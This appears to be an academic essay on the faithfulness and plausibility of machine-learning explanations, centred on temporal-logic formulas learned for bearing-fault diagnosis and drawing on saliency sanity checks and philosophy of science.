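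Helping people make better decisions wouldn't prove that a formula is faithful to the model either. A maintenance team might make fewer mistakes with a formula that doesn't describe how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. Sun accordingly treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

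### Checks that can fail

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, build on this argument and require that a check be able to refute the explanation. They criticise a method in which one copy of a language model describes an internal state in English and another copy tries to rebuild the state from the description. The description scores well if the rebuilt state is close to the original. For example, the first copy might write that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to rebuild the state, the second could be false without lowering the score.

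Šekrst and Geld prefer an experiment in which a model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers traced an intermediate step that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. If they had been wrong about the step, the answer would probably not have changed to Sacramento.

The thresholds and intervals in a bearing formula pick out certain signals, and test accuracy measures how well they do it. Accuracy doesn't test the further claim that high values come from rollers striking a fault. Chen, Lu and colleagues support that claim by comparing their formulas with the known failure mechanism, but it is hard to see how the comparison could have failed. They interpret conditions that require high values as a sign of impulse energy from the strikes, but their formula for a healthy bearing also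 requires high values, even though a healthy bearing has no pit for the rollers to strike.

Tests that don't depend on anyone's approval can be fairly simple. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes one for models that answer questions about photographs. It uses about 5,300 pairs of pictures, each made up of an original photograph and a copy from which an image editor removed one object. The test measures how far the removal shifts a model's answer probabilities. Faithful explanations should mention the object more often when its removal causes a larger shift. Across eight models, the explanations didn't do this reliably. Some left out an object whose removal caused a large shift, and others mentioned one whose removal had little effect.

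### A faithful rule that contradicted medicine

Faithful explanations can also look plainly wrong. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One program learned readable rules from patient records, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule described the records correctly, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would have put them in danger. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the researchers decided against using them on patients.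 They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they couldn't tell what else might need fixing.

Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model adds up a risk score from separate graphs, one for each feature, such as age or temperature, and a few for pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried. It also learned that asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lower the risk. The earlier project had not noticed the last two patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains them too.

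The asthma graph showed exactly what the model did, though a doctor who judged it by its agreement with medicine would have called it a bad explanation. Because the graph was faithful, its disagreement with medicine exposed a real danger in the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The edited model would agree with medicine and its graphs would be just as faithful, but the agreement would come from the person who redrew the graph.

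### Pictures from networks with random weights

The best-known examples of the opposite failure, an explanation that looks right but is unfaithful, come from image recognition. Saliency methods draw a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what a network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks, which could only memorise the images.

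Some methods passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed the first, because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network, produced strikingly similar pictures. They warn of confirmation bias, since a person who sees an object's edges highlighted may well think the network based its decision on them.

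*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that this result depends on the task. When images contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test.

Similar problems have appeared with sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into components that people can often label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that in many settings, components from language models with random weights scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoder itself at random values, and the interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

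An explanation can therefore be faithful or match what experts know without doing both. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) give a bearing example that does both in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?* They wrote a simple classifier that reports outer-race damage when enough of the envelope's energy lies at the outer-race fault frequency and its harmonics. This rule matches what engineers do because they modelled it on envelope analysis, and it is a faithful explanation because it is the whole classifier.

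| | Matches expert knowledge | Does not match |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The threshold rule of Decker and colleagues for outer-race damage | The asthma rule that Caruana and colleagues describe |
| **Not faithful** | Maps in the tests of Adebayo and colleagues that highlight the object even when the network's weights are random | The punctuation marks that Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system highlights when it is wrong |

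### A randomisation check for formulas

A formula from a temporal logic network would automatically pass the original weight test, because its thresholds and intervals are among the network's parameters and randomizing them gives a different formula. The judgement that the formula matches the physics needs testing instead.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing any such finding with results from systems that can't contain the mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. For bearings, one would keep the recordings, the signal processing and the network design, but shuffle the labels so that "inner race" is assigned to recordings at random. A formula learned from these labels could reflect inner-race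 damage only by luck. Its length would need a cap, because the training procedure of Chen, Lu and colleagues keeps adding parts while the error is high.

Bearing specialists would then score the real formula and, say, 20 shuffled ones for agreement with the failure mechanism, without knowing which was which. If *k* of the *B* shuffled formulas score at least as well as the real one, the usual estimate of the probability of such a result by chance is

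$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 shuffled formulas is as good as the real one, *p* is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If three are as good, *p* is 0.19, and the match would be weak evidence that the network had learned anything about inner-race damage.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained version that has random weights would show how much of a match comes from the design. Adebayo and colleagues point out that even an untrained network's structure affects its explanations. The network of Tian, Cui and Chen starts with filters shaped like the ringing after an impact and has a fixed limit of 6.3 milliseconds between events. Both would remain with random weights, so a specialist might see bearing physics in a formula from an untrained network. None of the three bearing papers reports such a comparison.

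### Comparing a network's reasons with an engineer's

Decker and colleagues came closer to a proper test, though with ordinary neural networks instead of formulas. They used Paderborn University's recordings of six healthy bearings, six with artificial outer-race damage and five with real outer-race damage from accelerated lifetime tests. They trained three networks to tell the healthy bearings from the artificially damaged ones at 1,500 revolutions a minute.

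They then applied four attribution methods, which give each part of the input a number for its contribution to the decision. For raw vibration, this only produces a scatter of apparently important moments. To get numbers for frequencies, they split the signal *x* into two factors with the Hilbert transform *H*, a standard tool of envelope analysis:

$$x = |x + iH(x)| \cdot \cos\big(\arg(x + iH(x))\big)$$

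The first factor is the envelope, and the second contains the fast oscillation inside it. Since the product is the original signal, Decker and colleagues could treat the envelope's spectrum as the input, hold the second factor fixed and leave the network unchanged. They then calculated what share of the attributions *a* fell on the set *E* of frequencies that an engineer would check:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in E} |a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

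*E* contained the outer-race fault frequency and ten harmonics, with a 2% margin because real bearings deviate from the formula. For faults that the threshold rule could also detect, the convolutional network had the highest share, followed by the recurrent network and then the fully connected one. The networks ranked in the same order on real damage, which they had not seen in training. All three missed many faults when the speed dropped to 900 revolutions per minute.

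| Classifier | Real faults found at 1,500 rpm | Faults found at 900 rpm | Correct alarms at 900 rpm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 95.6% | 58.1% | 99.4% |
| Recurrent network | 81.4% | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Fully connected network | 63.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Threshold rule | 75.1% | 84.4% | 65.7% |

(The threshold rule had an advantage, because Decker and colleagues chose the best threshold for each dataset separately.)

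The engineer expects a definite list of frequencies, so a network can score badly on this comparison, as the fully connected one did. A high share suggests that the network responds to the rate of the strikes, which is much more specific to outer-race damage than energy in a resonance band is. Agreement may also help in choosing a network that will work on real faults, but the evidence for this is thin, because two rankings of three networks would coincide by chance one time in six.

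The share shows how a network decides only if the attributions are faithful, and they may not be. The share ignores the sign of each attribution, but Adebayo and colleagues found that random weights scrambled the signs from integrated gradients, one of the four methods, while leaving the general picture recognisable. Integrated gradients also multiplies by the input, so a tall peak in the spectrum tends to get a large number even if the network has learned nothing about it. The threshold rule detects faults with tall peaks at the expected frequencies, which may partly explain why all three networks scored higher on those faults. This effect is less likely to explain the differences between the networks. A run with random weights would help settle the question.

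On the training data, the threshold rule found 81.5% of the faults, while every network found more than 99%. For the faults that the rule missed, scores were low because most of the attribution fell outside the engineer's frequencies. Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks used other characteristics of the signal. An engineer who accepted only matching explanations would therefore have to distrust many correct diagnoses.

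### If the formula is the network

Defenders of learned formulas have a good reply to the plausibility argument. A saliency map is separate from the network it describes and can misrepresent it, whereas the parameters of a temporal logic network are the formula. A proof by Chen, Lu and colleagues implies that the network's output is negative exactly when the signal violates the embedded formula. Defenders can therefore argue that the formula is known to be faithful to the network before any expert looks at it, and that the match with physics is an additional finding.

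Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated this kind of reply. They write that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody verifies it, and they would test such models the same way as any others. Their example is attention, the weights that a language network gives to the words it reads. Many researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that interpretation. A mathematical proof is much better support than attention had, but it applies to the formula inside the network. It takes a separate check to establish whether the printed formula is the same one.

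Even if the two are identical, the formula covers only part of the decision. In the system of Chen, Lu and colleagues, the formula starts from the 128 numbers left after signal processing, so an engineer who wants to know which vibrations led to a diagnosis has to trace the diagnosis back through that processing. The proof also doesn't cover the interpretation in terms of rollers and impulses, which people add afterwards.

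If the formula is faithful by construction, it would be just as faithful if it contradicted everything engineers know about bearings, as the asthma rule contradicted medicine. The match with physics therefore can't be a reason to believe that the formula describes the network correctly, though defenders of the reply want it to be one. It could still be a reason to expect the rule to work on other machines, or to think that the network has learned something true about bearings, but those are claims about the machine and need evidence from it.

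## The view that a match gives a hypothesis about the machine

Several philosophers of science take a middle position on what a match shows. They accept that a model that predicts well may have learned something true about the world, and that explaining the model can help people find out what it is. But they treat the result as a hypothesis that someone still has to test on the thing itself, which for a bearing formula means on bearings.

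### A possible mechanism and the actual one

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Emily Sullivan, 2022) starts with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin, which stand for people of two races, lie on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the moves continue until every coin stays put. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin stays put when as few as 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind.

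Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation, which identifies a mechanism that could produce segregation. A how-actually explanation would identify the mechanism at work in real cities, where the cause might instead be institutional racism. Getting from the first to the second requires evidence that real families move for the reason the model assumes. Researchers looked for this evidence only years later, and found limited support. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". She argues that link uncertainty, not a model's opacity, is the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with the model.

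Sullivan compares neural networks that are equally opaque. One recognises melanoma in photographs of skin, and doctors already had extensive evidence connecting the look of a mole with cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records, and there is less evidence connecting what it learns from those records with disease. It did badly on diabetes without complications, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors routinely test for diabetes at check-ups. She takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

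If she is right, making a model readable does little by itself to explain the machine. A readable formula and an opaque network with the same evidence behind them would be equally well linked to bearings. Part of that link is strong, because engineers know from other work that a pit causes strikes and that strikes cause ringing. The details have less support. The inner-race formula of Chen, Lu and colleagues requires a value of at least 0.05 throughout positions 58–66, but they offer no independent evidence that this window corresponds to the ringing of their test rig.

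Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan gives machine learning models too much credit as explanations. Jensen sees them as empirically grounded descriptions that lack the causal mechanism behind the patterns they find. A learned formula has data but no mechanism, the reverse of Schelling's model. Jensen's view seems to fit the bearing case better. A condition on positions 58–66 describes a regularity in some recordings but doesn't explain what causes it. People supply the mechanism, rollers striking a pit, when they interpret the formula, so the hypothesis to test is the formula together with its interpretation.

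### Using explanations to find hypotheses

Zednik and Boelsen (2020), in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that explanation methods are useful for choosing what to investigate. One of their examples is the counterfactual explanation, which gives a change in the input that would change the output. For a bank's credit-scoring model, the change might be a higher income. A customer who earns more will then get a better score, because the score is whatever the model computes.

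For a model that predicts diabetes, the same method might show that losing weight lowers the predicted risk. The model may be wrong about the body, so a real patient's risk could stay the same, but Zednik and Boelsen would still use the result to plan research. In a hypothetical example, the method pairs weight loss with the absence of sleep apnoea, and scientists then test whether excess weight causes diabetes only in people who also have sleep apnoea.

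A learned formula provides such counterfactuals without any extra method. The window in the inner-race formula can slide up by as many as five places, but it always includes position 64. If the value there drops below 0.05, the condition fails and the network no longer reports inner-race damage. This describes the network exactly but is a poor guide to the bearing, because an engineer who found a way to produce the same drop in a real machine would stop the alarm without removing the pit.

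### Why accuracy and faithfulness are not enough

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make the most exact case for evidence from outside the model. They write *f* for the phenomenon, treated as the true function from inputs to outcomes. Training produces a model *h*\* that approximates *f*, and an explanation method *E* then produces a description *g*\* of the model:

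$$f \xleftarrow{\;\phi\;} h^* \xleftarrow{\;E\;} g^* \qquad \text{with } g^* = E(h^*)$$

Each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates. In bearing diagnosis, *f* would map a vibration signal to the bearing's true condition, *h*\* would be the trained classifier, and *g*\* might be a list of the frequencies that influenced its classification.

People can check each link. They check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with the outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. But scientists usually want to know the structure of *f*, by which Oh and Jin mean its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation. Neither check uses that structure as an input, so Oh and Jin conclude that even perfect results on both cannot establish a claim about it. They support this with three cases in which the model gets steadily better.

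In the first, networks learned to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. They relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body, because the images of sick and healthy people came from different sources. Saliency maps correctly showed this reliance, just as they showed reliance on real signs of disease. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals, so ordinary testing exposed the problem.

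In the second case, a misleading cue holds in every population anyone can test. Oh and Jin suggest the way staff position patients for the X-ray as an example. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a model that uses the cue and a model that detects the disease make identical predictions wherever the cue holds. If the cue fails somewhere, the problem belongs to the first case. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but nobody finds one. Someone has to create that example by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone alike, and both require knowledge of the phenomenon.

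In the third case the model is right about every possible input and uses no misleading cue, but it may still work differently from the phenomenon. Sullivan describes two programs that illustrate this, though she uses them to make another point. One computes 7! by setting up a chain of multiplications and then working back through it, and the other keeps a running product. Both return 5,040, so nobody could tell them apart by their answers. Suppose one scientist's model shares the structure of the phenomenon and a colleague's doesn't, but both models have perfect predictions and perfectly faithful explanations. If each scientist believes that the explanation describes the world, the first is right only by luck.

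McCormick (2026), in *Position*, reaches a similar conclusion about observational data in general, where many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same relationships.

Oh and Jin therefore reject how-actually claims that rest only on reliability and faithfulness. They accept a weaker use, in which the explanation supplies a candidate hypothesis, but only with outside support. The explanation describes only an instrument unless it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is already known (as in experiments on planetary orbits), or can be tested on the phenomenon.

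### When the formula is the model

Oh and Jin's argument is about explanations added after training. In a temporal logic network, the formula is the model. If the printed formula is the one the network computes, *g*\* equals *h*\* and the second link becomes trivial, but the first link is unchanged. Their argument still applies, because their third case already assumes perfect faithfulness. A formula can be the whole model and still give the right verdicts for reasons that have little to do with how a pit makes a machine vibrate.

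The bearing researchers could object that, besides measuring accuracy and faithfulness, they compare their formulas with the established theory of strikes and resonance, which is the kind of outside evidence Oh and Jin ask for. That comparison is probably enough to make the formulas serious candidates, but the theory supports only the parts of a formula that repeat it. Engineers knew before any training that damage causes impulses and that the structure rings. The network added the thresholds and the windows, including two windows in the inner-race formula where values must stay low, and Chen, Lu and colleagues derive none of these from bearing theory. These details are new knowledge if they are right, but they still need testing.

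A formula may match a known failure mechanism partly because the model's designers built in the structure. Oh and Jin consider a model whose architecture allows only mechanisms of the right kind. A faithful explanation of that model may well describe the phenomenon correctly, but only because the designers assumed the structure when they chose the architecture. Similarly, a temporal logic network can only express formulas that combine thresholds over intervals, so learning such a formula doesn't show that bearing damage has that form. The fixed limit of 6.3 milliseconds in the network of Tian and colleagues is a more specific example of something the designers built in.

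Even when constraints fix a model's parts and the connections between them, they can leave open how each part works. At that lower level, the model can again differ from the phenomenon while making the same predictions. Designers could specify every detail by hand, but then nothing would be left for the model to learn.

The idea of shared structure is harder to apply to diagnosis. A pit in a bearing causes vibration, and a classifier infers the pit from the vibration, so the classifier's steps can't mirror those of the machine. At best, each condition in the formula picks out a trace of some step in the physical process. A condition on the spacing of bursts could do this, since the spacing depends on how often balls pass the pit. A threshold on a window that straddles two frequency components is much harder to connect with any particular step.

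### The reliabilist reply

The philosopher Juan Durán sets a different standard in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (2023). He argues that people can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without seeing how it works, as long as it is reliable. He looks for signs of reliability outside the algorithm, such as validation, the competence of the people who built it, agreement with established science, and debate among researchers.

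Durán argues that high accuracy alone does not justify believing an algorithm's output. His main example is a network from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of accuracy. When its developers retrained it with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some regularity in the photographs. Durán denies that this could justify calling anyone a criminal, because neither the algorithm nor its output was connected to accepted research on crime. By contrast, a system called BenevolentAI used known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs when it proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, and other scientists could then debate the proposal.

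On this account, a match with bearing physics connects the classifier with established knowledge, which gives engineers another reason to believe the verdict "inner race". Readability does less to justify the verdict. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that it is circular to justify an output by pointing to the same functions that produced it. People who defend readable formulas may find this account awkward, since it supports the value of a physics match but not of readability as a justification.

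Oh and Jin agree with Durán about predictions and disagree only about mechanisms. Each position seems right for a different decision. A planner deciding whether to open a machine needs a reliable verdict and can do without a theory of how the pit formed, but preventing the next failure requires knowing what causes failures. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, add that when reliabilism is meant to guide action, a responsible assessment must also rest on reasons available to the person concerned and take the ethical stakes into account.

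### Would lubrication help?

In their 2022 paper, Chen, Lu and colleagues repeat Chen, Liu and Chen's advice to add lubrication, writing that avoiding energy concentration in this way "will reduce the risk of system failure".

These are causal claims about machines. The philosopher James Woodward worked out a standard for such claims, the interventionist account, in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y* or its probability. An intervention must set *X* regardless of what normally determines it, affect *Y* only through *X*, and be independent of the other causes of *Y*. Experimenters often use random assignment to meet the last condition.

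Seeded faults meet this standard fairly well. The experimenter chooses which bearings to pit with an electrical discharge machine, regardless of their age or the state of their grease. If everything else on the rig stays the same, a difference in recorded vibration between pitted and healthy bearings is evidence that the pits caused it.

The advice concerns lubrication, but no bearing in either experiment failed for lack of lubricant, and neither paper reports greasing a damaged bearing to test the effect. Seeding the faults also removed the connection between poor lubrication and pits that the advice depends on, so no number of such recordings could show whether better lubrication prevents pits.

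To support the advice, somebody would have to show that

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{set lubrication to adequate}) < P(\text{failure} \mid \text{set lubrication to poor})$$

A suitable experiment would randomly assign new bearings of one type to adequate or poor lubrication, then run them at the same load and speed until they fail. This is feasible, since Paderborn University has already produced real bearing damage in accelerated lifetime tests.

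That experiment would test whether lubrication prevents pits. A fault alarm, however, should go off only when a pit already exists, and the maintenance team then needs to know whether more lubricant would slow the damage. Answering this would take a second experiment on pitted bearings, half of which get extra lubricant.

Vibration would be a poor measure of success in the second experiment, because the lubricant might cushion the strikes without slowing the growth of the pit. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that hypotheses drawn from explanation methods should make predictions that their rivals don't share. They use a measure of explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. For a hypothesis *H* and a new piece of evidence *e*, with all earlier evidence taken as given, it is

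$$\mathcal{E}(e, H) = \frac{P(H \mid e) - P(H \mid \neg e)}{P(H \mid e) + P(H \mid \neg e)}$$

The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that *H* does nothing to explain the evidence. In an invented example, *H* is "lubricant slows the damage", the only rival is "lubricant just cushions the strikes", and both are equally likely at the start. If each gives a 90% chance of quieter vibration, *H* stays at 50% whether or not the vibration drops, and the measure is 0. Engineers could then open the bearings and measure the pits. If *H* gives a 90% chance of smaller pits in the lubricated group and the rival gives 10%, finding smaller pits would raise *H* to 90% and not finding them would lower it to 10%, so the measure is 0.8. Somebody has to inspect the bearings because the vibration data can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

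Whether the formulas can identify a bearing that needs lubricant is a separate question. Answering it would require running them on recordings of undamaged bearings with poor lubrication. If the healthy-bearing formula still held and none of the fault formulas did, the formulas would not help workers choose between replacing a part and lubricating it, as Tian and colleagues want them to do.

Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to show that people can find a remedy without understanding its mechanism. The naval surgeon James Lind demonstrated in a trial that lemons worked, but he did not know why. The British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797, yet the remedy failed from time to time for more than a century because people had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or switched to West Indian limes. The failures went unexplained until vitamin C was identified in the 1930s.

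The bearing papers describe a well-understood mechanism but report no trial of their advice, unlike Lind, who ran a trial without knowing the mechanism. The advice is probably sound as general maintenance but riskier as a response to an alarm, because a technician who greases a pitted bearing and sees the alarm stop may leave a failing part in the machine.

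## Does the printed formula state what the network computes?

The proof by Chen, Lu and colleagues covers only the formula inside their network, which can differ from the printed one. Defenders of learned formulas assume that a network computes the formula printed in the paper's table, and many of their critics accept this.

### The soundness theorem

In the temporal logic network of Chen, Lu and colleagues, each unit in the third layer receives 128 margins and sets the interval in which a predicate has to hold. To do this, a small network inside the unit, the encoder *E*, turns the margins into two numbers. A rounding step *Q* converts these into the start and end of an interval. Another small network, the decoder *D*, then turns the interval into a weight for every position:

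$$(h_1, h_2) = E(\rho_1, \ldots, \rho_{128}) \qquad \tau_1 = Q(h_1) \qquad \tau_2 = Q(h_1) + Q(h_2) \qquad w = D(\tau_1, \tau_2)$$

The unit uses the margins and weights to compute "always" as a weighted "and" over positions, and "eventually" as a weighted "or". The fourth layer's "and" unit and "or" unit then combine the results, and the final "and" joins their outputs.

The weighted "and" averages all the parts if every margin is positive, and otherwise counts only the failing ones. The weighted "or" of *M* parts is the mirror image:

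$$g^{\vee} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max(w_i\rho_i,\,0) & \text{if some } \rho_i > 0 \\[4pt] 1 - \sqrt[M]{\prod_{i=1}^{M}(1 - w_i\rho_i)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The soundness theorem then states, for a signal *x* and the embedded formula φ with weighted robustness $\rho^w$:

$$\text{output} \ge 0 \iff \rho^w(x, \varphi, 0) \ge 0 \implies x \text{ satisfies } \varphi$$

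$$\text{output} < 0 \iff \rho^w(x, \varphi, 0) < 0 \implies x \text{ violates } \varphi$$

Chen, Lu and colleagues only sketch the proof, but it is easy to complete for positive weights. An "and" gets a positive score when all its parts are positive and a negative score when any part is negative. An "or" gets a positive score when at least one part is positive. Every layer therefore passes on a score with the right sign, so the output has the right sign.

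### Dropping the weights

The paper prints its formulas without the weights, on the grounds that the weights don't help interpret the faults. Leaving them out can be harmless, for example when a formula has three parts with weights 0.5, 1 and 2.

| Margins of the three parts | Weighted "and" | Same, with all weights at 1 | Ordinary "and" (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.084 | 0.056 | 0.02 |
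| −0.02, 0.05, 0.10 | −0.003 | −0.007 | −0.02 |

The weights strongly affect the size of the score but not its sign. In the bottom row the first part fails, and no weight on the other two can make up for it. An ordinary artificial neuron would add up the weighted margins and get 0.24, a positive score despite the failed part, so a formula without weights would be badly misleading for that kind of neuron.

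The best defence of the printed formulas is that, if the verdict depends only on the sign, a reader who ignores the weights gets the same verdict as the network. But that reader does not learn the relative importance of the parts. Yan and Julius (2021), in *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, used weights to express this importance in an earlier weighted network, where parts with higher weights had more influence on the overall score.

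The size of the score is not much use as a margin. Chen, Lu and colleagues train their network towards an output of 1 for the fault and −1 for everything else, and they warn that the resulting score does not measure how well a signal satisfies the formula. To measure that, they suggest dropping the weights and calculating ordinary robustness.

The defence works for a network that answers a single yes-or-no question, and each of the four networks was tested that way. But a maintenance department would presumably run all four on the same recording. If two answered yes, it would need some way to choose between them, and if it chose the one with the higher score, the weights would matter again.

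The theorem also has a small gap. The definition of weighted logic requires positive weights, but training sets small weights in the fourth layer to zero. Suppose an "or" unit has one part with zero weight, which holds, and one part with positive weight, which fails. The printed equation gives a score of exactly zero, which counts as satisfied, even though the formula without the zero-weight part is false. The program probably avoids this by deleting the part completely. It must handle missing parts specially in some way, because the healthy-bearing formula is a single "or", which leaves the "and" unit with no inputs. If that empty unit had a score of zero, the final output could never rise above zero.

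### Intervals that may change with the recording

The encoder is a more serious problem. Its inputs are the margins of the recording under test, so different recordings can get different intervals. But the paper prints one interval for each clause, such as positions 58–66 in the inner-race formula, and does not explain how that interval was obtained from the encoder. The encoder may have learned to return the same interval for every recording, in which case the printed formula is right.

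If the encoder picks a separate window for each recording, the network computes whether the values stay above 0.05 throughout that window, which is not what the printed formula states. The encoder could pick a window where this condition is easy to meet for recordings with inner-race damage, and one where it is hard to meet for all the others. The diagnosis would then happen in the encoder, which nobody can read. The theorem would still be true, because the output would have the right sign for the formula embedded for each recording, but that formula would differ from one recording to the next.

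This would be easy to check. Chen, Lu and colleagues published their code, and anyone with the trained network could list the intervals it selects for all 880 recordings. If each clause had the same interval in every recording, the printed formula would state what the network computes.

The decoder raises another doubt because it assigns a weight to every position, not only those in the interval. The paper's notation for "always" refers to the chosen interval in one line and to the whole signal in the next. If "always" covered the whole signal, the property that makes the weights safe to drop could also make the printed formula wrong. For example, a single low value at position 100, with a margin of −0.04 and a weight of only 0.001, would give a score of about −0.0000003. Because that score is negative, the clause would fail even though every value in the printed window was high enough.

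If the printed inner-race formula is roughly right, the program must ignore positions outside each clause's window. The formula requires values of at least 0.05 in one window and below 0.04 in another. No signal could satisfy both clauses if they covered all 128 positions, yet the network recognised inner-race damage without error.

### A classifier on top of the formulas

In the 2024 network of Tian and colleagues, the intervals depend on the recording being tested, because the network uses that recording's margins to pick out important moments and merge them into intervals. The interval of 7.8–17.8 milliseconds in the inner-race formula may therefore describe one recording or a typical one, and the paper does not specify which.

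The diagnosis also depends on how high the true formulas score. The network sets the score of every false formula to zero and passes the positive scores to a final classifier, which chooses the condition of the bearing. Suppose only two formulas are true of a recording, one for the inner race with a score of 0.10 and one for the outer race with a score of 0.30. If the classifier halves the outer-race score, it compares 0.10 with 0.15 and reports outer-race damage. If the outer-race score drops to 0.15, it compares 0.10 with 0.075 and reports inner-race damage. Both formulas are true in both cases, so a reader can't predict the diagnosis just from knowing which formulas are true.

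Tian and colleagues omit the weights from their tables for much the same reason as in the 2022 paper. The omission is a bigger problem here because the weights help determine the size of the scores, and the classifier uses that size.

The formulas for their own test rig make the problem concrete. The network sorted every recording from this rig correctly when it used power spectra. Two of the printed formulas are:

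| Condition | Printed formula, for normalised power |
|---|---|
| Healthy | At least 0.4028 throughout 732–841 Hz |
| Inner race | At least 0.3266 somewhere in 16–78 Hz, or at least 0.0006 somewhere in 795–904 Hz, or at least 0.0006 somewhere in 2,119–2,228 Hz |

The bands 732–841 Hz and 795–904 Hz overlap. A recording that satisfies the healthy formula has a power of at least 0.4028 in the overlap, far above the 0.0006 that the inner-race formula requires, so it must satisfy the inner-race formula too. Somebody who applied the two formulas by hand would find inner-race damage in every bearing that passed as healthy, but the network made no such mistakes. Unless the table contains an error, the network can't be classifying recordings by whether they satisfy the printed formulas.

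The inner-race formula also overlaps with the one for rolling elements, which holds if the power reaches 0.3415 anywhere between 16 and 109 Hz. A single peak of 0.35 at 20 Hz satisfies both formulas. The rig's shaft turned about 19 to 21 times a second, so even the ordinary vibration of a slightly unbalanced shaft would fall in the 16 to 109 Hz range.

The printed formulas for the Case Western Reserve recordings also have an extra operator in front, added after training. With it, a formula counts as satisfied if it holds at any point in the first millisecond, which allows a shift of up to 12 samples at 12,000 samples a second. This makes each printed formula more permissive than it would be without the operator.

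The printed equation for "and" in the same paper also looks wrong. When one part fails, it averages the margins of all the parts and reverses the sign, whereas the 2022 version uses only the failing parts. With weights of 1 and margins of −0.10, 0.02 and 0.02, a false formula would score +0.02. This is probably a misprint of the 2022 equation. If the program used it, the score's sign would no longer show whether a formula is true, and the soundness theorem would not apply.

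### What the symbols refer to

An engineer can learn very little from a formula, even an exactly correct one, if nobody can trace its symbols back to the machine. In the 2022 formulas, positions such as 58–66 are places along four joined frequency components, not points in time.

To turn position 58 back into hertz, a reader would need to know the order of the four components and the exact method of thinning, but the paper gives neither. The order isn't obvious because software for this kind of splitting can list the components either by frequency or in the order it computes them. Two engineers could therefore agree that the formula describes resonance but have different frequencies in mind.

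The predicates in the 2024 formulas are even harder to interpret, because the network learns its sixteen filters from a random start and Tian and colleagues don't print any of them. The network also rescales the filter's output, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in each short stretch before comparing the result with a threshold. A threshold of 0.1289 can't be interpreted without all of these steps, so nobody could apply the formula to a new recording using the paper alone.

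Each filter has one threshold, which different formulas share. The outer-race formula requires filter 7 to reach 0.3873 within the first millisecond, and the rolling-element formula requires the same filter to reach the same value between 14.0 and 17.1 milliseconds. The same event therefore counts towards outer-race damage or ball damage depending on when it occurs, although a reader who saw only the outer-race formula might take it for the signature of a ball striking the outer race. Only the timing and the other clauses can distinguish the two faults.

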